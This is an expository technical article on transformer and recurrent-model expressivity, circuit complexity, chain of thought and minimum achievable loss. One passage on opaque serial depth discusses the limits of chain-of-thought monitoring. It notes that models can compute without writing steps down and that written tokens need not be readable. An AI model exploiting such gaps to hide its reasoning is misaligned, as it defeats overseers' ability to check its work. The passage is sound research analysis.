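| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | 0.798 | 0.720 | 0.674 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 | 1.39 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 | 1.48 |
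| The same hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 1.48 |

The most direct test of whether state tracking explains the hybrid's gain is to remove the negative eigenvalues. In the synthetic programs, this destroyed the hybrid's ability to track long lists of updates, but on ordinary benchmarks it made almost no difference at the two largest model sizes. This is strong evidence against the state-tracking explanation. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, but point out that Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues might still be able to solve some NC1-complete problems. Steifer shows that such a layer can at least compute parity if the input repeats every bit, though parity is in TC0.

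The Mamba-2 results fit the expressivity account better. Mamba-2 is in TC0, and hybrids built with it did worse than the transformer at the largest size. However, Gated DeltaNet differs from Mamba-2 in other ways. For example, it can overwrite the value stored under one key, which may help with recall. Mishra and colleagues also found Mamba-2 slightly ahead of Gated DeltaNet on Wikitext, so the ranking isn't the same everywhere.

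Another possible cause is the short convolution in Gated DeltaNet layers, which mixes each token with the three before it. Olmo 3 has none, and Merrill and colleagues didn't test the hybrid without it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that adding similar lightweight local mixing to transformers let them handle reasoning chains two to four times as deep. The convolution can't be the whole explanation, because the Mamba-2 layers also contain one.

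Differences in optimisation could also explain the gains. During the 7B runs, gradient spikes became more frequent for Olmo 3 but stayed rare for the hybrid. Ai2 attributed the gains to the architecture rather than training dynamics because they persisted at larger scale. But an architecture can also help by making training more stable, which would produce a persistent gain without any need for state tracking.

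Hyperparameters are a less likely cause in the smaller experiments, where all models used the same settings. Merrill and colleagues didn't tune each architecture separately, but they based the settings on Olmo 3, so any bias should favour the transformer. None of the ablations isolates regularisation, but it seems an unlikely explanation because it mainly prevents overfitting, which is a minor problem when a model trains on a large supply of fresh text.

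Model size accounts for part of the benchmark gap. In the 1B group, the hybrid has 16% more parameters than the transformer. The scaling-law fits correct for this difference, but the table shows uncorrected scores.

### Which words the hybrid predicts better

If state tracking caused the improvement, the improvement should appear mainly on words that depend on state tracking. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the two 7B models word by word. The hybrid's advantage was 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly disappeared where the text repeated a long earlier phrase, which attention can copy. It was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones.

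Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help the model follow the people, objects and events in a text. But any general improvement would probably be larger on content words, because there are more of them to choose from. The difference remained after Li and Merrill controlled for word frequency and difficulty, which makes a general improvement a less likely explanation but doesn't show that the model tracks state.

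They also tested the models on artificial texts. One kind assigns different attributes to two people, continues with unrelated material, and ends with a question about which person has one of the attributes. The hybrid did better at this, and the transformer fell below chance at some distances between the attributes and the question. Nothing in the text changes the attributes, so the task needs only recall, which a transformer can express. The gap therefore seems to come from what the models learned rather than from the TC0 limit.

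An average loss can hide such differences. Among three models with about 1 billion parameters, the pure recurrent model and the transformer had similar overall losses. The recurrent model was better on content words that didn't continue a repeated phrase, but 0.1 to 0.2 nats worse on words that completed a repeated five-token sequence. The hybrid did well on both. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) describes a link between these differences and state tracking only as a possibility.

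### Other hybrids

Other studies also suggest that recurrent models benefit from some attention. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), scores on recall tests rose with the share of attention layers, and most designs with three linear layers per attention layer matched or beat a full-attention model. General language scores hardly changed with the ratio. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that purely linear models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters were worse at retrieval than transformers with added local mixing, even though several training choices favoured the linear models.

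Comparisons between released models are weak evidence about expressive power, because the models' training data differ so much. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, Falcon H1 7B, which runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer, scored 65.7 in mathematics and 45.3 in code. Olmo Hybrid, trained on half as many tokens, scored 55.1 and 32.4. Qwen 3 8B, a transformer trained on six times as many tokens as Olmo Hybrid, scored 67.2 and 46.2.

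Developers have also chosen different recurrent layers. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Qwen and Kimi hybrids use Gated DeltaNet, while Granite and Nemotron use Mamba layers. Merrill and colleagues, whose state-tracking proofs depend on negative eigenvalues, note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use them.

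## Transformers given more sequential steps

Besides adding recurrent layers, another way past TC0 is to run an unchanged transformer more times. The TC0 bound covers a single forward pass, which computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far. To generate 100 tokens, a model makes 100 passes, and each pass takes the previously generated tokens as input. If one pass has a circuit of depth k, the whole process has a circuit of depth about 100k. When the number of generated tokens grows with the input length, this depth grows too, so the proof that places the model in TC0 no longer applies.

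A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that a model writes and reads back before it answers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its effect as resetting the depth to zero, because once the model writes down a result from its last layer, the first layer can use it at the next position.

### One swap per written token

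A model with a chain of thought can track the cups by writing out the new row after each swap. If each of the 120 rows has its own token, n swaps take n tokens, and one more gives the answer. To write a row, the model needs the row it has just written and the next swap on the list. A feed-forward network can then look up the new row.

Finding the next swap is harder because the model must match the number of rows it has written to a position in the list of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) do this with averages in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. At the third swap, an attention head averages a value of 1 at the start marker and 0 at each of the two tokens before the swap, which gives 1/3. When the model is about to write the third new row, another head takes a similar average over the marker and the two rows already written, and also gets 1/3. The layer turns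 each average x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is largest when the averages are equal, so attention picks out the third swap.

The same construction works for any finite automaton, so a transformer with fixed weights can recognise any regular language if it may write n + 1 tokens for an input of length n. The proof assumes log precision, average-hard attention and a normalisation step that can select part of a vector.

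### How power grows with the number of tokens

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved early results of this kind. They used circuit complexity to show that, under the usual conjecture, fixed-depth transformers can't directly solve certain problems in arithmetic and linear equations. They also showed that with a chain of thought, transformers can solve these problems and carry out dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones.

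Li and colleagues generalised this to all circuits. In their construction, the model writes the value of one gate per token. For the circuit x₂ AND (NOT x₁) with inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. The model can therefore simulate a circuit with T gates in T tokens, however deep the circuit is. Constant precision and a width proportional to log n are sufficient.

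This theorem allows a different network for each input length, because the circuit's wiring is in the position vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths and simulate a Turing machine instead of a circuit, with one token per step. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. The model never stores the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, then looks up the last symbol the machine wrote there.

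Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. If the model reads n tokens and writes t, it makes about n + t passes, and each attends to at most n + t tokens. The simulation therefore takes about (n + t)² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. If t is polynomial in n, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. If t is proportional to n, they can solve every problem a Turing machine can solve in linear time, but none that requires much more than quadratic time.

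A logarithmic number of tokens adds almost no computational power. If the model writes ten binary tokens, only 1,024 different chains of thought are possible. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing for each one whether the model would have written every token given the ones before it, and output the answer from the one chain that passes. For an input of length n, c log₂ n binary tokens allow nᶜ chains, which is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays in TC0. The number of copies of the checking circuit doubles with each added token, so a thousand tokens would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰ copies.

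Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutations from S5. The models solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. A chain of thought also supplies more training labels, which alone could explain the improvement. To test this, they trained a third group of models with the same partial products as labels but didn't let the models read them back. These models didn't solve the task well either. This result applies to shallow networks, since Liu and colleagues trained 16-layer networks that did learn S5 at length 100 from such labels.

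### How few tokens are enough

The cups construction writes one token per swap. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that a much shorter chain of thought can't work if each attention head reads only one position. In this model, regular languages in AC0 need no chain of thought, and all others, including parity and the cups problem, need a number of tokens proportional to n. The bound doesn't depend on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

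The proof fixes some input bits in a way that draws every attention head towards them. Each vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n. Fixing a limited number of further bits for each written token determines the whole chain of thought. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free at the end, but the answer can no longer change. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit flips the answer.

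Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for other problems. Computing the middle digit of the product of two n-bit numbers takes at least on the order of n tokens, and they give a method that writes the whole product with about n log n tokens. Finding the median of n numbers also takes on the order of n tokens. The bound for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph is proportional to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of points.

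In experiments on parity with strings of up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded when they wrote the running parity after every bit, or after every second or third, but failed when they wrote it less often. Writing dots instead of the running parities helped much less, even with far more dots than bits. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains of thought whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

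But real attention can average over many positions, and average-hard transformers can compute parity without writing any intermediate tokens. To track five cups through n swaps, log-precision transformers are known to need more than logarithmically many tokens if TC0 ≠ NC1, but this bound is far below n. Li and colleagues prove that, with log precision and polynomial width, a chain of T tokens is equivalent to a circuit of about T gates in which each gate may compute any function in TC0. Such a gate can look up the combined effect of log₂ n swaps in a table of polynomial size, so a number of tokens proportional to n/log n is enough. This is hardly practical, since for 1,024 swaps the table would need ten billion entries, one for each possible list of ten swaps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers can learn any much shorter chain for such problems.

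### Depth that grows with the input

A model can also take more sequential steps without writing anything, by using more layers for longer inputs. Liu and colleagues' tree construction does this for the cups, but its weights depend on the length of the list, and it omits the connections that carry each vector past a layer unchanged. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* removes both restrictions. It proves that for every regular language, one transformer with fixed weights can recognize the language on inputs of any length n by repeating an eight-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. At each repetition, the block must compute which positions to combine next, which requires dividing position numbers.

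If the weights can differ from layer to layer, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track the cups through n swaps. That is 29 layers for 64 swaps and 77 for 262,144, so a large model of ordinary depth could, with the right weights, track a very long list of swaps in a single pass.

Repeated layers can also find paths in graphs. The first repetition finds which points are connected by a path of at most two edges, the second finds which are connected by a path of at most four, and so on. For a graph with n points, this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 32 layers for 128 points. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens (about 2.1 million for 128 points), one for each way of joining two shorter paths at a midpoint.

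To see how much depth training requires in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on 100 million sequences from A5. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest prefix n on which the best model reached at least 95% accuracy. The depth d followed the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

with an r² of 0.93. On this line, six layers are enough for about 23 permutations and 24 layers for about 310. Each doubling of the length takes nearly five layers, compared with four in their construction and one in the tree of Liu and colleagues.

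Increasing width helped much less than increasing depth. In six-layer models with widths w from 128 to 1,024, the length followed n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, so doubling the width added only about seven permutations. If that line continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match 24 layers. This fits the theory, which requires the width to grow faster than any polynomial in n if TC0 ≠ NC1. Both fitted lines describe trained models, whose weights may not be the best possible, and the line for width is based on only four widths.

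### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Polynomially many blank tokens let a fixed-depth transformer compute everything in TC0 but nothing beyond it, because they add no sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove this for average-hard attention in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, using the blanks to evaluate the logical sentences that describe TC0. If a sentence has two variables, i and j, and the text has 100 tokens, the model gets 10,000 blanks, one for each pair of positions. The blank for i = 3 and j = 7 stores whether a part of the sentence is true for that pair. To evaluate "for most j", attention averages over all the blanks with i = 3. Each level of the sentence takes one layer.

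Repeating layers as well lets transformers solve larger classes of problems. TCᵈ is defined like TC0, except that the depth may grow in proportion to (log n)ᵈ. Transformers with polynomially many blanks and about (log n)ᵈ repetitions solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. TC1 contains NC1, so a logarithmic number of repetitions is enough to solve the five-cups problem and evaluate every Boolean formula.

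The table compares these additions for transformers with log precision. The exact results for written tokens assume average-hard attention.

| Added to a fixed-depth transformer | What it can then solve |
|---|---|
| About log n written tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n written tokens | All regular languages, but nothing far beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |
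| Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC0 |
| Polynomially many blank tokens and (log n)ᵈ repetitions | Exactly TCᵈ |

Svete and colleagues extended the results on repetition to softmax attention and to constant precision. With constant precision, the class is ACᵈ, which has the same depth as TCᵈ but no majority gates. Since AC¹ also contains NC¹, a transformer with constant precision, blank tokens and a logarithmic number of repetitions can track five cups. Without repetition it can't compute parity, so the proof that extra depth helps here doesn't depend on any conjecture.

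The model must write its tokens one after another, which can take a very long time if there are polynomially many, whereas repeated layers process all positions at once. But if the number of repetitions is limited to a fixed power of log n, the model can solve only problems in NC, those that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, some problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, need a long chain of thought or very many repetitions.

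*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer with repeated layers can carry out any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. When both methods are limited to logarithmically many iterations, repeating layers can do more than chain of thought, under standard conjectures.

### Learning to write the steps

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, so the training doesn't specify which intermediate steps to write. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse when this training leads a model to use a step-by-step method.

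In their task, the model reads the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and must name the end of that point's chain. With the links A→B, D→E, B→C and E→F and the starting point A, the answer is C. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can't do this in one pass for long chains, because a solution would also solve the word problem of S5. A single layer is enough if the model may write out the points along the way. Writing stops when the model reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward only if that end is the right one.

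A model could move back and forth along the correct chain for a long time and still get the full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless favours stepping straight forward, provided that a fixed share c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end. For chains of length n, making every step correct with probability at least 1 − ε takes training time on the order of n²/(cε²). The learned rule then works from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training.

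If every example starts farther from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain's length, such as a tenth, training makes almost no progress for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer depends on its other choices. If the chance of a jump is 10% per step, about 73% of three-step attempts contain no jump, compared with about 0.5% of fifty-step attempts. On long examples, the reward therefore gives almost no information about which steps were good.

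The proof covers a simple one-layer model with linear attention, in which training changes only the attention weights. The model must also start with a slight preference for moving forward, which stands in for what a language model learns in pretraining. The theorem for easy examples also excludes examples of medium difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute this exclusion to their method of proof, since including such examples did no harm in experiments.

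They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. The next table shows accuracy on problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty reflects how much reasoning a problem requires.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked much better than training on the target problems, even when the training set left out the hardest ones. Easy problems still helped in a separate experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems constant. Training on very easy problems alone failed. The theory predicts the direction of these results but not their size, since a model that had learned nothing useful would be unlikely to solve half of the hard problems. Some of that ability probably came from pretraining.

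Here, easy examples help the model find a rule that it can repeat across passes, much as short lists in training on A5 helped the model build up depth within a pass.

### Computation inside and outside the text

Today's reasoning models have a fixed number of layers in each forward pass, so any longer sequence of dependent steps has to go through written tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. They calculate upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and provide a program that does the same for other networks. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less opaque serial depth than models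 that use all of them.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets a specific standard for which intermediate steps count as interpretable. By that standard, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It depends on the architecture, the training recipe and the way a model is deployed, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it. This suggests that when training teaches these models to reason for longer, the extra sequential steps are in the text they generate.

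That gives people who monitor AI systems a reason to read the chain of thought, but not a guarantee that it contains everything important. The 24-layer networks trained on A5 tracked about 300 permutations in one pass, so a model can do a fair amount of sequential work without writing it down. The theorems also don't require the written steps to be readable. A model needs 120 distinguishable tokens to track the cups, but they don't have to mean anything to a reader. Repeating layers would further weaken the case for monitoring, because it adds sequential steps that never appear in the text.

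Extra steps change what a model can predict only if it takes them before it predicts. In ordinary pretraining, the model gets one pass for each token of a document, and the TC0 bound applies to that pass. A document that lists swaps and then names a cup gives the model no place to write the intermediate rows. In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe hidden text as a way around this. A distribution over documents that is too complex for circuits of bounded depth may become simple enough when it is extended to include hidden notes. For the cups, the notes would record the row after each swap, so the model would need to compute only one swap to write each note. Yang and colleagues propose letting models write such notes at any point during pretraining, with a training loss that balances immediate prediction against further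 thinking.

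## How the lowest achievable loss depends on the architecture

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth transformer must get the five cups wrong on some lists. But training loss is an average over documents, and a mistake on one list in a billion would hardly raise it. The TC0 bound's effect on loss therefore depends on how well a shallow circuit can do on typical lists. For the group A5, such a circuit can barely beat guessing once the lists are long enough.

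### Sixty possible products

Suppose a source prints n random elements of A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, and then prints their product. The Bayes-optimal predictor has a loss of 0 bits on the last token because the elements determine their product, just as the swaps determine the cup in the documents that list swaps and then name a cup.

If the list is unknown, all 60 possible products are equally likely. A predictor that ignores the list and gives each product probability 1/60 loses log₂ 60 ≈ 5.91 bits. Every architecture can do at least this well, so its bounded optimum loses between 0 and 5.91 bits on the product.

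### Disguising a hard list as a random one

In A5, a masking trick rules out the possibility that a circuit is right on most lists but fails on a few hard ones. Miles and Viola (2014), in *Shielding circuits with groups*, credit the trick to Joe Kilian.

To multiply the list g₁, …, gₙ, draw random elements r₁, …, rₙ from A5, let r₀ be the identity, and replace each gᵢ with rᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢrᵢ. For three elements, the new list is

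g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃.

Each r cancels against the inverse that follows it, so the product is g₁g₂g₃r₃, and multiplying by r₃⁻¹ gives the original product. Whatever the original list was, the new list is equally likely to be any list of n elements. A circuit that is correct on a fraction c of random lists can therefore be used with a fresh mask to find the product of any list with probability c.

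If c is above one half, repetition makes the answer reliable. For example, with c = 0.6 and about 205n independent masks, the chance that the most common answer is wrong falls below 60⁻ⁿ. There are 60ⁿ possible lists, so at least one choice of masks gives the right answer for all of them, and a circuit can have that choice built in. The masked copies run in parallel, each masking step is a small table lookup, and threshold gates count the votes. The circuit has constant depth and polynomial size.

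If a TC0 circuit family had accuracy at least a fixed margin above one half at every length, it would therefore yield a TC0 circuit family that solves the word problem of A5 on every list, and TC0 would equal NC1. This argument needs the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ to hold for nonuniform circuits, because the circuit for each length has its own built-in masks.

The limit on accuracy implies a minimum loss. If a model's top guess is wrong, that guess received at least as much probability as the correct token, so the correct token has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 1 bit. A model with accuracy c therefore has an average loss of at least 1 − c bits. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, there are arbitrarily long lists for which a fixed-depth transformer's loss on the product is about half a bit or more.

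### Almost no better than guessing

Half a bit is a large underestimate. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) proves that for any constant k, the accuracy of a TC0 circuit family on random lists is at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ once n is large enough. The result follows from a theorem of Miles and Viola, and the paper also gives a direct proof based on masking.

Voting doesn't work at an accuracy of, say, 2%, because some wrong answer may be more common than the right one. The direct proof also makes r₀ random, which gives the circuit's errors the same distribution for every list. A larger circuit can store this distribution, run many masked copies and find which of the 60 possible products best explains their answers.

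Two products would be hard to tell apart only if multiplying by some element u other than the identity left the error distribution almost unchanged. The same would then hold for every conjugate huh⁻¹. These conjugates generate A5, so the distribution would be almost uniform and the original accuracy would have been almost exactly 1/60.

S5 behaves differently because a circuit can determine whether the product is even or odd by counting the odd permutations in the list. That leaves 60 possible products, and guessing among them gives an accuracy of 1/60, twice the chance level of 1/120. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that no TC0 circuit family does noticeably better.

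These bounds assume something slightly stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1, namely that every TC0 circuit family gets at least one list wrong at every sufficiently large length. TC0 ≠ NC1 alone implies failure only at infinitely many lengths, so it guarantees the accuracy bounds only at infinitely many lengths. For AC0 circuits, Miles and Viola proved a similar result without assuming any conjecture.

A limit on the loss follows in two steps. The bound on accuracy also covers circuits that use random bits, including one that draws its answer from a transformer's predicted probabilities. That circuit is right with a probability equal to the average probability that the transformer gives the correct product. This average is therefore at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ. Because −log₂ is a convex function,

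average loss on the product ≥ −log₂(1/60 + n⁻ᵏ),

which approaches 5.91 bits as n grows. On long enough lists, the best fixed-depth transformer is thus practically as bad as a uniform guess. A single DeltaProduct layer can represent the exact solution, with a loss close to zero.

The effect on average loss depends on how often a token is the product of a long list. If one token in 1,000 were such a product, the gap between a fixed-depth transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor on these tokens would add at most 0.0059 bits per token to the average. About seven tokens in 1,000 would have to be such products to explain Olmo Hybrid's lead of about 0.04 bits over Olmo 3.

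### What trained transformers reached

*Ceiling of a Task* tests transformers with two, four and eight layers that had to output the running product after every element. On A5, accuracy on the full product collapsed at length 16 with two layers and at length 64 with four, but was still 88.6% at length 64 with eight. On longer lists, the networks tracked only about the first 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

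The solvable group A4 × Z5 shows how much loss can come from training rather than architecture. TC0 circuits can solve its word problem at every length, but four-layer networks were right only 25% of the time on lists of 128 elements. Their predictions almost always identified which of 15 sets of four elements contained the product, which takes only counting, but were at chance within the set, which adds 2 bits to the loss. Measured against the best TC0 circuit, almost all of this excess loss comes from training.

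Networks that learned to write down every running product before answering got every A5 list right, up to length 128. When the experimenters replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1/60 expected from guessing. This matches the theorem, since one pass over a text without the products can do no better on long lists. But as with parity, accuracy also fell to chance on the solvable groups, where a single pass could in principle reach 100%, so the drop alone doesn't show that a single pass couldn't find the answer.

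Training also failed when the networks output only every second product, or fewer. Their accuracy stayed at chance, even though a four-layer network can track about 30 elements in one pass.

Similar caution applies to the tests on mathematics problems. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, so a single pass can solve at least that share. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a single pass can reach on this benchmark, and a better-trained model may also solve some of the other problems in one pass.

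In another test, Qwen3 models had to track which of 60 possible orientations an object was in after a series of rotations described in words. The 32-billion-parameter model, which could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 4% after sixteen. A tree that combines rotations in pairs needs only four levels for sixteen rotations, so the failures reflect what the model had learned and how much it could write, not the TC0 bound.

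### Sources that favour attention

The A5 source favours recurrent models that can multiply permutations, whereas copying favours transformers. If a source outputs n random tokens from a vocabulary of D words and then repeats them, the Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on the repetition.

A recurrent model with a state of b bits can carry over at most b of the text's n log₂ D bits, so its average loss per repeated token is at least

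log₂ D − b/n.

Suppose a state-space model reads a random text of 4,100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and then has to repeat it. If its state holds 32,000 bits, its loss is at least 7.8 bits per repeated token. This minimum approaches 15.6 bits as the text gets longer if the state size stays fixed. A two-layer transformer can copy long random texts almost perfectly, so its loss on the repetition can be close to zero.

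On long texts, the best transformer beats the best fixed-state recurrent model at copying, and the best DeltaProduct model beats the best fixed-depth transformer on A5. The copying result is unconditional, but the A5 result depends on TC0 ≠ NC1 if the transformer has log precision. The two families therefore have different limit objects, and each fails to match the Bayes-optimal predictor on a source that the other can predict.

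Two architecture families can have different lowest achievable losses even if both are inside TC0. Consider a source that prints a long run of 1s, equally likely to have odd or even length, followed by the correct word, "odd" or "even". At finite precision, Mamba's output stops changing during a long run, so it makes the same prediction in both cases and its loss on the last word is at least 1 bit on average. A log-precision transformer can compute the run's parity, so its loss on that word can be close to zero.

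### Fixed length and growing length

All these gaps appear as texts grow. At any fixed length, a large enough model of any family can close them. For example, there are 60¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ possible lists of ten elements from A5. A sufficiently wide and precise network with either attention or recurrent layers could gather the whole list into one vector and look up the answer, though it would be impractically large.

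The order of the limits therefore matters. If the length n stays fixed while size grows, the lowest achievable loss L* falls to the entropy H. If depth stays fixed while n grows, L* − H on the A5 product approaches 5.91 bits for transformers, even if their width grows polynomially with n. For this reason, *Ceiling of a Task* fixes a circuit's depth and the exponent of its size before defining the best accuracy. Otherwise, a large enough lookup table would raise the ceiling to 100% at every length.

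Ordinary scaling looks more like increasing model size at a fixed context length, and larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. Context windows have also grown, from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 256,000 or more. But a binary tree needs only seven more levels to cover 256,000 tokens than to cover 2,048, so the gap on A5 need not appear if depth grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the context length.

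Recall requires more of recurrent models, because the state they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. But one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 8 million bits, and 256,000 random tokens contain only about 4 million. So neither proved limit necessarily affects a large, well-trained model at today's context lengths.

Letting input length grow while depth stays fixed better describes a trained model given longer and longer inputs. The model's weights and number of layers no longer change, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, its predictions on A5 products must eventually become little better than guessing.

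### Why a complexity class is not an optimum

TC0 can't be a limit object, because it is a set of problems and a limit object is a predictor. The class doesn't specify which texts are common or how heavily to penalize a mistake. It may also have no best member for a given source, because each circuit family in TC0 has some fixed depth, and a deeper family, also in TC0, may predict better. An optimum exists only after one has chosen the source, the architecture and the limits on its size, depth and precision.

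The table compares the families on texts that grow without bound. The number of layers is fixed in every row except the last. Recurrent states grow more slowly than the text. Entries about five cups assume TC0 ≠ NC1 where the corresponding theorem does. The last column informally describes what the bounded optima would approach, based on each family's known abilities, and none of these descriptions is a theorem.

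| Family | Complexity class | State tracking | Recall | Candidate limit object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Inside TC0 | Four cups, but not five | Any earlier token | Best predictor that uses a fixed number of rounds of counting and lookup |
| The S4 model and Mamba | Inside TC0 | Mamba can overwrite memory cells but can't compute parity at finite precision | Limited by the state | Best predictor that uses fading sums and recently stored values |
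| Mamba-3 and similar models with rotations | Inside TC0 | Solvable groups, given enough layers | Limited by the state | The same, with counters that wrap around |
| DeltaNet, DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 | Inside PNC1 | Five cups | Limited by the state | Best predictor that uses a limited summary with linear updates |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Can solve L-complete problems | Five cups | Limited by the state | Best predictor that uses a limited summary with nonlinear updates |
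| Hybrid of attention and DeltaNet | Includes NC1, given blank tokens | Five cups | Any earlier token | Best predictor that combines tracked states with lookup |
| Transformer with about log n repetitions | Exactly TC1, given blank tokens | Five cups | Any earlier token | Best predictor that uses a logarithmic number of rounds |

For many sources, several rows have the same limit object. For example, if the next token depends only on simple counts, a transformer and a suitable recurrent model may both reach the Bayes-optimal predictor. The rows differ only if the source contains something that one family can compute and another can't.

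### Information that a family can use

Predictive V-information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* introduced in 2020, expresses these differences in bits. In place of L*, it uses H_V(Y|X), the lowest expected log loss on Y that a set V of predictors can achieve after seeing X. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing X. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

This measures, in bits, how much X helps that kind of observer predict Y. If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much X reveals about Y.

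For the A5 source, where X is the list and Y is the product, the mutual information is 5.91 bits. The V-information for fixed-depth transformers approaches 0 on long lists if TC0 ≠ NC1, while for DeltaProduct models it is close to 5.91 bits. For S5, the mutual information is log₂ 120 ≈ 6.91 bits, but TC0 circuits can use only about 1 bit, which is whether the product is an even or odd permutation.

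Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when someone processes X. The 2020 paper gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the public key determine the message in principle, so decrypting it adds no Shannon information, but it makes the message far more useful to a reader. A chain of thought has the same effect on the A5 source. The list already determines all the running products, but when a transformer writes them down, the V-information about the final product rises from nearly 0 to nearly 5.91 bits.

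A hybrid can set the weights of its attention layers or its recurrent layers to zero, so a large enough hybrid can match the best transformer or recurrent model of a given size on any source. Pure transformers and fixed-state recurrent models cannot always match each other in this way, because neither family contains the other.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. A trained model's loss on new text is an upper estimate of H_V(Y|X), because the best predictor in the family does at least as well. For families that are not too complex, the 2020 paper proves that the estimate from N examples has an error on the order of 1/√N. The proof assumes that the estimate uses the family's best predictor for those examples, which training a neural network may not find.

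### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are becoming more alike as they improve. They propose that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is that a larger set of functions is more likely to contain the best representation, if one exists, so larger models, "even of different architectures", should tend towards it.

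Huh and colleagues measured the similarity between two models by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item, such as a picture with its caption, they found the closest items in each model's vectors and calculated how much the two groups overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better. The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers leave open whether this is strong alignment with noise or weak alignment.

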